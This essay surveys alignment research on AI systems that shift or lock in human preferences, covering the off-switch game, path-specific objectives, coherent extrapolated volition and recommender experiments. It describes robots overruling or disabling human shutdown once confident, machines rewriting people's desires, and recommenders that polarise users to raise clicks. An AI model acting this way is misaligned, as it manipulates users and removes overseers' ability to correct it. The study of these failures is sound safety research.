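Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves more room for values to change. They explain it with an envelope that contains the machine's reward function. If somebody filled the envelope an hour ago, the machine can't affect its contents. If the machine has to obey whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the message itself. In the third version, the machine has to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the machine on. The machine can still put a message in the envelope, but this gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

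The same trick makes any learning process uninfluenceable, meaning that the answer depends only on facts the learner cannot alter. The designers choose a default policy π₀. For each environment μ that the machine might be in, they define the probability of a reward function R as:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h), summed over all the histories h

The machine works out what the learning process would have concluded if the machine had followed the default policy. Its actual actions do not appear in the formula.

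Armstrong and colleagues tested this on the grid where an agent can ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The default policy was to walk straight to the mother, which made her answer the correct one. This method led the agent described earlier to the stethoscope when both parents would have said "doctor". Each move cost 0.1 points. The table gives two other cases and scores both agents by what the mother would say:

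| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then to the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent already knows her answer. But the answer counts only once the agent has heard it, so the agent wastes four moves. When the parents answer independently, the ordinary agent scores 5.2 by its own measure. If the parents are certain to agree, but are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the two agents behave alike and both score 5.2.

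The counterfactual agent does well here partly because the designers could say exactly what the default policy was and what counted as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers of a real system would need to settle much of this rigorously in advance. What people would have wanted without the machine also becomes harder to work out the longer it runs. After thirty years, any answer is a guess, and the people living with the machine may disagree with it.

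### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell would rather not give the machine a fixed objective at all. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, remarks that people who get three wishes from a genie always use the third to undo the first two. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie allows no such correction, and Russell wants machines that do. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives designers three principles, which he repeats in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

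1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. In the model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use to study this, a robot is considering a plan. The plan is worth U to a person, and U may be negative. The robot can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows U and decides correctly, the expected values are:

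- going ahead: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good, because the person will stop it only when it is bad. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell contrasts this with a robot whose fixed objective is to fetch coffee. That robot has a reason to disable its off-switch, because "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

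The obvious objection is that the robot stops deferring once it is certain. Suppose the plan is worth 100 if it is what the person wants and −100 if it isn't:

| Robot's confidence that the person wants the plan | Going ahead | Waiting, if the person never errs | Waiting, if the person errs 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20 | 60 | 55 |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| 99% | 98 | 99 | 94 |
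| 100% | 100 | 100 | 95 |

If the person never errs, the advantage of waiting shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain. If the person sometimes errs, waiting becomes worse than going ahead well before the robot is certain. In this example, the robot overrules the person once it is more than 95% sure, because it then rates its own judgement as more reliable than theirs.

Russell accepts the reasoning behind the objection. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he says that a machine that knew the objective would never ask permission. His essay adds that uncertainty about the objective makes a difference only while the machine can still get new evidence. If it can't, it may as well average over the possibilities and treat the result as a fixed objective.

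Russell doubts that machines will reach that point, because people do not fully know their own preferences. He has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he doesn't know whether he would like it. In *Human Compatible*, he also proposes that the machine give every logically possible preference at least a tiny probability. This rules out complete certainty, but the table shows that a robot can stop deferring without being completely certain.

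How much this matters depends on whether the confident machine is right. If it is, it overrules people only when they are mistaken about what they want. But a wrong theory of how behaviour reveals preferences can also make a machine confident. The AI that takes desperate drug-seeking as proof that someone always wanted heroin would explain away their protests. People most need the off-switch in such cases, and the machine's uncertainty gives them little protection there.

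Uncertainty by itself also does not stop a machine from changing what people want, since the first principle does not specify which moment's preferences count. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, reports Russell's answer that the machine should optimise human preferences themselves instead of a proxy for them. The reader doubts that this is possible. It would at least remove the machine's reason to fake evidence of what people want, but it would not rule out really changing their desires, because the evidence would then be accurate.

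The same summary contains a more promising answer, in which Russell treats preferences as about whole lives, as if people could watch films of the lives open to them and choose one. The would-be novelist would presumably reject the film in which a machine operates on their brain. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of the book, reports that Russell also asks whether someone who prefers A could ever sensibly choose to prefer B. Usually they couldn't, though a smoker may well want to stop wanting cigarettes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he still lists the incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy as an unsolved practical problem.

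### Giving no credit for changing the user

One approach to that problem is to leave the incentive in the world but keep it out of the machine's calculations. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good score for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example. Their *path-specific objective* counts the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part:

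score of action a = the value of the outcome if everything else responds to a, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

They illustrate this with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates as though they will stay on the path whatever it does. Barging then looks useless, and the agent takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route, because the path is clear. It has no reason to push the person in or to pull them out.

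If a system treated Bob's views as delicate, with doing nothing as the default, it would have to score conspiracy theories as Bob would if the system had done nothing, so it would never show him any. Farquhar and colleagues point out that several earlier proposals are special cases of this approach, including the method of Armstrong and colleagues and the practice of learning a model of someone's preferences and then freezing it.

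They also tried path-specific objectives in a simulation of a system that recommends articles. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and the system earned a point for every click. Users who got good recommendations came back more often, which the designers were happy to reward. Users also became more interested in the topics they saw, and the designers treated those interests as delicate. The researchers compared three ways of estimating how interests would have developed by default, including freezing them at their starting values. All three slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations.

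None of the three stopped the drift, however. Even random recommendations changed people's interests a little, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often. The system no longer had an incentive to change its users, but its accurate recommendations still changed them as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only for things that are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them rarely do harm. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalising, so the system would radicalise the user even though it gets no credit for doing so. They know of no general way to prove that something is stable. The assumption of stability also looks weaker for the machine in the thought experiment than for a recommender system, because a machine that rebuilds the world to suit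 people will have enormous side effects on what they want.

### Preference lock-in

The main objection to all this is that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues examine what happens if a system judges everything by the person's initial cognitive state θ₀, much as in Hibbard's formula:

U = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

This works well if Bob starts out in his natural state, because the system leaves him alone. But suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. It then earns 100 points for each step it shows him conspiracy theories and loses 100 for each step it doesn't. If he returns to his natural state, it shows him more and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. This is *preference lock-in*, which means holding people to the preferences they had at one moment and blocking later change.

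A less fanciful example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot learns his preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, it may encourage those patterns, which he would otherwise have come to question. Relearning his preferences from time to time might not help, because by then he may repeat the ones the chatbot has reinforced.

Lock-in can affect whole societies too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes how values change through cultural drift, the replacement of one generation by the next, and sudden shifts in circumstances. A powerful enough machine switched on in 1800 and told to follow that year's values might have defended slavery for centuries. According to the reader's summary of *Human Compatible*, Russell expects a machine's conduct to improve as people's ideas do. But if the machine is scored by people's ideas as they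 change, it again has a reason to steer those ideas.

Judging outcomes by initial preferences does not even guarantee that the machine leaves those preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues show this with the "writer's curse", which they adapt from Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that judges outcomes by his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, although by then he rates every step at −10.

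This is a different problem from the one Hibbard set out to solve. The assistant changes Derek because the life he wanted has that effect on people like him, not to make him easier to satisfy, and he becomes miserable. It gives no weight to the wishes of Derek the poet, who wants to stop, though one could say it is respecting his earlier wishes, since he said that happiness didn't matter.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

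Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement they use:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | The system has a free hand, because earlier objections count for nothing |
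| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Lock-in, and the writer's curse |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | No credit for helping people improve on how they would have developed anyway, and the writer's curse remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they would have developed | Often leaves the system little or nothing it may do |
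| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later steps | Clickbait still pays, and the system plans badly |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person's judgement that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

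Optimising the final-reward objective would convert Bob in a single step, because the converted Bob gives that step 100 points and the natural Bob would have given inaction only 10. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to how chatbots are usually trained, where people judge an answer after they have read it and it has affected them.

"Natural shifts" is close to what Armstrong and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues propose. It avoids much of the lock-in, because the standard changes when people would have changed their minds on their own. But it handles cases like Diana's poorly. Her AI trainer nudges her to exercise when she is tired, and she is glad of it afterwards. If she would have stayed on the sofa without the nudge, the system has to judge the nudge as she would have from the sofa, where she doesn't want it.

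Under ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the system may follow a policy only if every reachable version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making things worse for another. The first requirement rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the natural Bob objects, and nudging Diana, because the arithmetic is the same. Doing nothing passes by definition, even though the converted Bob rates it at −100 a step.

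The eight objectives therefore either permit some unwanted influence or forbid nearly all action. Carroll and colleagues show this with tiny examples, which prove that each objective fails somewhere but not how often it would fail in practice. An objective that does badly with therapy may be adequate for booking flights. They also point out that people manage to help friends and relatives whose preferences change, without an agreed theory of how to do it. This is somewhat reassuring for everyday assistants, but less so for a machine that will enforce its objective forever, because one bad case could then be permanent.

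### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly tries to separate acceptable changes of preference from unacceptable ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) calls a change "legitimate" if an AI should take account of it. The AI should give people's later moral judgements more weight if they are better considered than the earlier ones, but treat mere fluctuation as noise. The paper argues that designers need to know why a preference changed before they can decide how the AI should treat it. This approach would help Charlie, because his later doubts about his own thinking would count. But designers would still find it difficult to apply when the AI has influenced the person's reflection.

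Carroll and colleagues suggest that systems might also consider *meta-preferences*, people's preferences about how their preferences change. Alice could tell her assistant that it may teach her about nutrition but must not soothe her out of caring about her health. This stays close to judging by what people want now, but lets them approve some kinds of change in advance. It would also let a smoker ask for help losing the desire to smoke. But people may not foresee which changes they would later be glad of.

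*Constructive Alignment* builds on this suggestion. It regards ParetoUD as too cautious, and argues that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers do, so the task is to govern the influence. The system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, but only within certain limits. One limit concerns *inner coherence*. People have short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of who they are and more general values, and these can conflict. Somebody may take on extra work to support their family and find that the hours are damaging family life. If D(t) measures how far these layers favour different actions at time t, the limit is:

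Σ γᵗ D(t) ≤ ε

Here γ sets how much later conflict counts, and ε is the total conflict the designers will tolerate. A second limit, *reflective endorsement*, caps how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back at the end on everything that happened.

These two limits would not stop Muehlhauser and Helm's machine. People who want only to lie on the ground have no inner conflicts, and if asked at the end, they would endorse everything the machine had done to them. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because it relies on the judgment of people the machine has already changed. *Constructive Alignment* also requires that changes in people's values rest on sound beliefs, that manipulation stay within bounds, and that people end up with more power over their own lives. Those requirements would have to provide most of the protection from the machine,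 and designers would first have to decide which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

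## The case for resolving contradictions on people's own terms, or leaving them

A machine that judges outcomes by what people want now has little guidance when those wants contradict each other. Hibbard's method forces an answer by making each simulated person give every future a number. Muehlhauser and Helm's machine removes the contradiction by changing what the person wants. Some writers would rather have a machine work out how people would settle the contradiction themselves. Others think many apparent contradictions don't need settling, or that the machine should ask people.

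### What people would want if they knew more

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend value extrapolation to solve the problem they describe. They start from second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. If Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, a machine that brings her cake satisfies one desire and frustrates the other. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest aiming instead at values that include more of the desires people want to have.

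The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His *volition*, roughly what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to have box B. Yudkowsky extends this from a single fact to a person's whole outlook. His proposed machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would then act where these predicted wishes agree.

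His method measures how far such a prediction can be trusted:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself. A man who would not want a banana if he got one, and would complain if he didn't, is muddled about bananas.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today.

Muddle reduces the weight of a wish, so a mild and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a firm and clear one held by 10%. If spread and muddle grow too large, the machine must not guess, but leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down. This machine therefore does less when it finds a contradiction, unlike one that rewrites desires to remove it.

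Muehlhauser and Helm see several advantages in extrapolation. People who notice a contradiction in their preferences sometimes change them to remove it, so reflection may resolve many contradictions without outside help. Extrapolation also leaves room for moral progress instead of locking in people's current preferences. The resulting values may be simpler, and so easier to give to a machine. Different people's values may also converge. In their example, one man wants to worship Jesus and another Allah, and their desires might move closer if both learned that neither exists. Either man would say that the machine had started from a false premise, so the result depends heavily on what the machine treats as true.

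The person who prefers a villa to a bungalow, the bungalow to a tent, and the tent to the villa may still hold all three preferences after reflection. They could then resolve the contradiction by giving up any one of the three, and their choice may depend on which argument they hear first. Yudkowsky calls this "spread", and the machine should leave the decision to them.

### How extrapolation differs from rewriting

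An extrapolating machine models people without altering them. Yudkowsky imagines reaching into someone's mind, adding knowledge, letting them think for a year and seeing what they believe after growing up for fifty more. The machine only estimates the result. Hibbard's machine also relies on a simulated person's answers, but it simulates the person as they were at the start rather than someone they might become.

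A machine that only models a person may still end up altering somebody, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person may itself be a person. Yudkowsky acknowledges this worry. Requiring simulations too crude to be conscious would limit their accuracy and might also bias them.

Extrapolation can also lead back to editing real people. Mary's extrapolated self may well want her craving for cake removed, which would give the machine grounds to remove it. But extrapolation rules out changes that the person would never have authorised. Presumably few people's better-informed selves would ask to lie on the ground forever, so the method should block that outcome if the extrapolation is sound. Yudkowsky jokes that one could also call it extrapolation to imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpret the waving of its leaves.

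Whether people would endorse the result depends on which version of them judges it. Rewired people endorse the rewiring, so their approval counts for nothing. The approval of people as they are today counts for more, but they may be unable to understand what their extrapolated selves want. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful friend should never go beyond the point where you would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle. He would let a machine go further, but it should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, that may justify protecting the world's cheesecakes, but it does not justify filling our lives with them.

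This safeguard is weaker than it first appears. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky makes the rules about agreement optional, because they could make it too hard to correct the programmers' initial mistakes. He also says the whole essay went out of date within two days.

Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only accept or reject it. He expects anyone living today to find something horrifying in even a very good future, just as most people in 1800 would have been horrified by the year 2000. An easily shocked judge would therefore block moral progress. But without a judge, nobody alive would have approved the plan. He leaves open whether to appoint one.

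Muehlhauser and Helm list further open problems, including which extrapolation method to use, whose values to include, and whether a machine could do the calculation without causing harm. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends the goal only to designers who are extremely confident they can align an AI with a complicated target.

### Why watching people is not enough

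Before a machine can extrapolate Mary's wants, it has to know what they are. If she is imperfectly rational, it cannot learn them from her behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into conduct. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. Write π for everything the person would do in every possible situation. An explanation of the person fits if:

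p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so further observation can teach it nothing. Even then, every possible R fits. For any R at all, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Here are four explanations of why Mary eats cake every evening:

| What Mary wants | How she chooses |
| --- | --- |
| To do exactly what she does | She always picks what she wants most |
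| To do anything except what she does | She always picks what she wants least |
| Nothing at all | She acts automatically, whatever she wants |
| To eat less cake, although it tempts her | She usually chooses sensibly but gives in when she is tired |

Most of us would accept only the last. But all four predict the same behaviour, including what she says, so her complaints about her own weakness do not show which is correct.

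Scientists usually resolve such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The first three explanations need little more than a description of what Mary does. A sensible explanation must also record how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are among the simplest. They argue, without a formal proof, that the sensible one is more complicated.

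Simplicity cannot even tell a person's wants from their opposites. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Mary pursues her wants with ordinary human weakness. She would behave in exactly the same way if she wanted the opposite and her irrationality led her to act against her own wants. The two explanations are about equally complicated, and a machine that chose the wrong one would work against everything she cares about.

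Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that because people manage to understand each other, people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable. They could not have learned these from observation alone. A machine needs some of these assumptions too, and someone has to choose them, but people don't agree on all of them. When researchers in the 1970s asked about the Allais gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

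In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine can end up rewriting a person even when it correctly knows what that person wants. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Mary's life would score 50 by her real preferences if she acted on them perfectly, but she manages only 40. A machine designed to maximise this score gains 10 points by overriding her choices and making her pursue her own goals perfectly.

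It may be tempted to go further. Suppose it can give her new preferences that score 100 because they are so easy to satisfy, and that living by them would still score 49.9 by her real ones. If it assigns a probability of just 1% to the idea that the new preferences would count as what she really wants, the expected score is:

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.9 ≈ 50.4

This is more than the 50 she could reach with her own preferences and perfect self-control. The machine can assign a very low probability to the new preferences being really hers and still install them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model cannot yet represent a person's mental integrity or self-determination, which the machine violates here.

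Looking at how people reason might help show what they want. In another of their examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, which Bob can beat only with four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to please Bob by losing to him and trust his confident manner. Her action is the same either way, but someone who could read her reasoning and knew what each step referred to could tell which she wanted.

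Muehlhauser and Helm hope for something similar from neuroscience. The brain seems to have several systems for judging value, and the one that plans deliberately may contain a consistent utility function that our habits obscure. If so, much human incoherence is superficial. But it is itself a normative assumption to treat the planning system's values as Mary's real ones and her love of cake as interference.

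Stuart Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes letting people make that judgement, so that something counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, regards it as one. Armstrong looks for influences people don't want on their decisions, such as prejudice, and for standards they want to meet but don't, such as consistency over time. Mary's craving is then a defect because she regards it as one. Someone who enjoys cake without regret has nothing to correct, even if a doctor disapproves.

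These higher preferences need checking too. Armstrong retells a joke about a diner who chooses apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Most people would want to avoid choosing like this, and might adopt a rule that extra options should not affect how they rank the others. But a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks this rule, because when someone adds a larger slice, the guest switches to the one that used to be largest. Few people would call that a mistake, but a machine that enforced the rule because people said they liked it would treat it as one.

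Armstrong's machine would therefore also need people's views about when a rule should yield. It could influence those views through the questions it asks, so he suggests it might learn from behaviour it cannot affect, such as what they did last year. He wants it to stay close to the higher preferences people hold most strongly.

### When an apparent contradiction is no mistake

Extrapolation treats contradictions as something reflection should resolve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often have good reason not to fit a utility function, because some of their values are *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common scale. One example is a choice between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and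 yet not regard them as equally good, which the paper calls a *preferential gap*.

A gap differs from indifference in how it responds to a small improvement. Suppose somebody scores the options separately for freedom and security, and prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one:

| Option | Freedom | Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 9 | 2 |
| Stay, with a small pension | 9 | 3 |
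| Emigrate | 3 | 8 |

They prefer staying with the pension to staying without it, but have no preference between emigrating and either of those. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give all three options the same number, which would make the pension worth nothing.

These preferences are incoherent in the sense used so far, but they do not contradict each other. The machine can provide either option without frustrating a preference between staying and emigrating, because the person has none. Muehlhauser and Helm's claim that no world could satisfy incoherent preferences therefore does not apply to gaps in preferences.

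A machine that infers preferences from behaviour could easily miss the difference. On Monday, the person has to choose between staying and emigrating, and picks staying. On Tuesday, the choice is between emigrating and staying with the pension, and they pick emigrating. They would always rather have the pension than not. If the machine treats every pick as a preference, it concludes that they prefer staying to emigrating, emigrating to staying with the pension, and staying with the pension to staying without it. Those preferences form a circle, so the machine may try to fix a contradiction that the person doesn't have.

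Defenders of expected utility reply that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Someone with the pension might swap it for a place abroad, since they prefer neither, then swap that for staying without the pension, and end up worse off despite agreeing to each step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent decision theory, under which a person never accepts an option worse than one they have already turned down. The person would then refuse the second swap because they had already given up the pension, and could keep the gap in their preferences without losing anything.

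The same rule would protect the person with the villa, the bungalow and the tent, but it would also make them refuse a swap they want. Without the rule, a trader could charge them a small fee to swap the tent for the bungalow, another to swap the bungalow for the villa, and a third to swap the villa for the tent. They would pay three times and end up where they began. With the rule, they pay once and stop at the bungalow, because they like the villa less than the tent they have already given up. They refuse the villa even though they like it more than the bungalow. The person with the gap never has to refuse a swap they want. Circular preferences therefore seem to be a weakness, though perhaps a minor one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument that competition would drive such traders out of the market. In any case, the person who has the preferences bears the loss, and seems best placed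 to decide whether the weakness is worth fixing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against machines that fill such gaps for people. If designers program a system to rank every career, it may steer a student towards the one it ranks highest before the student has formed a preference. They want AI systems to represent the gap instead and show people that they face a hard choice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think incomplete preferences could be useful in machines, too. An assistant that receives a different task in each conversation and tries to score as highly as possible over all of them has a reason to manipulate people into giving it easier tasks, which is called an influence incentive. If the assistant instead ranks the ways of doing each task but has no preference between one series of tasks and another, it can still work well, and it gains nothing by changing what people ask for. They admit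 that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

More broadly, they propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of targeting preferences. The people a system affects should negotiate these standards. A good assistant would not operate on a client's brain, even if the client's wants were inconsistent. This approach is sensible for systems with limited roles. For a machine that reshapes the whole world, though, people would have to agree on its role, and their values would conflict again in that negotiation.

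### Telling acceptable changes from unacceptable ones

People's values will change while they use AI systems, whether or not anyone extrapolates those values. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems must neither cause *illegitimate* changes of value nor prevent *legitimate* ones. She compares two people who come to love jazz. One change seems fine and the other disturbing, and since both people end up with the same harmless taste, the difference must lie in how they acquired it.

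Her preliminary test is self-determination, which is roughly whether people can direct and correct the change. It handles some of the earlier cases well. Diana knows that her AI trainer is nudging her to exercise and can presumably tell it to stop. Alice does not notice her assistant soothing away her concern about her health, so she has no chance to object. The test also rules out rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground, because afterwards they no longer want anything else.

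A harder case is someone who expects to change and signs an agreement now that restricts what they can do later. If they come to resent it, enforcing the agreement and ignoring it would each override a choice they made for themselves. It is also unclear whether deep values change at all. People may mostly change their views about how to achieve what they value. If so, a machine would have to know which of Mary's wants were fundamental, and it cannot learn that from its observations.

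Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, want to protect this capacity for self-direction separately. They argue that a machine built to do what people intend will tend to change their intentions, even if it is truthful, never coerces anyone and does not seek power. Each recommendation may lead the person to consider fewer options, until they intend whatever the machine suggests. In their simulations, an AI could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They suggest a fixed limit on how far an AI may affect people's values.

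*Constructive Alignment* contains a formula for such a limit. It compares a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = the distance between E[θₜ] under π and E[θₜ] under π₀

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t. The designers set a maximum for Δ(t) at any one time and a budget B for its sum over all times.

This would stop a machine from quickly turning novelists into people who want only to lie on the ground, but it is crude. A lasting change counts again at every step. If a music teacher's AI moves a pupil 0.1 from the baseline and the pupil stays there for 1,000 steps, the change uses up 100 units of the budget, even if the pupil welcomes it. The formula also compares averages, so it would register no influence from a system that was equally likely to push someone five units left or right.

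Much also depends on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education the baseline might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. It concedes that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and that designers cannot say which changes are improvements without further moral commitments.

Another of its rules forbids the AI from making people's factual errors worse. The rule doesn't cover moral disagreements. It would let a doctor's AI correct a patient's mistaken belief about a drug, even if the patient then wanted something different. Fred's diamond is the same kind of case. Both involve little of what Yudkowsky calls distance, and they are probably the safest contradictions for a machine to help resolve.

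### Asking instead of deciding

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, addresses the everyday version of this problem in chatbots. Its 2025 versions ranked instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. If two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. When a request is unclear, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong guess against the burden of asking. OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own.

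The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models likewise tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a business gives Claude conflicting instructions, one permissive and one cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. It should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Users may rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, and judging what they would endorse is value extrapolation on a very small scale.

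These rules settle conflicts between instructions more easily than conflicts between wants. Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. On its own, the rule that later instructions win would let her cancel that instruction when she got hungry, which is what she was trying to prevent. A standard of reflective endorsement would support her earlier instruction, but the model would then have to judge whether she was more reflective when she gave it or when she tried to cancel it.

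Asking a person what she wants is better than guessing, as long as the machine does not assume that she knows her own mind perfectly. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men saw pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Most missed the switch and readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, praising the smile even when the woman they had really chosen looked solemn. A machine that misreported people's earlier answers to them could probably get many of them to defend wants they never had.

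## Whether trained systems change what people want

Recommender systems and chatbots are the nearest real counterparts to the desire-rewriting machine, because they learn from people's reactions and can influence those people in turn. Three claims about them need separate evidence: that they can shift what people want, that training rewards them for doing so, and that the systems in everyday use shift people's wants because of that reward. A recommender might change its users by accident, as the accurate recommendations did in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, and training might reward a chatbot for influencing people even if it lacks the skill to do so.

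*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) offers a test for the claim about systems in everyday use. A recommender exploits *user tampering* if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect users' preferences. Nobody can retrain a commercial platform's system in such a world, so early research relied on simulated users.

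### Recommenders with simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with simulated users whose tastes can drift, depending on what they expect to see. A recommender repeatedly offers each user a selection of items, and the user picks one. The better the pick matches the user's taste, the more engagement it produces. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the long term. They then scored each pick against the user's taste at the time, their starting taste, and the taste they would have developed under random recommendations.

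| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users into one narrow range of tastes. Their eventual choices had about zero value when judged by their original tastes. The short-term recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. Adding the other two scores to the training objective removed most of the shift and reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%.

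Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender suggested 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side. It then mostly showed posts from the opposite side, which the user rarely clicked on, and for the second half it returned to the user's own side. Suppose that eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the left-wing user's chance of clicking from 40% to 75%. The recommender loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks by showing them, but gains 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 over the last 15 recommendations. If posts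 had no effect on users, the recommender would gain nothing from the middle stage, so the strategy meets the definition of tampering. The recommender did not use this strategy on centrists, since it could not polarise them.

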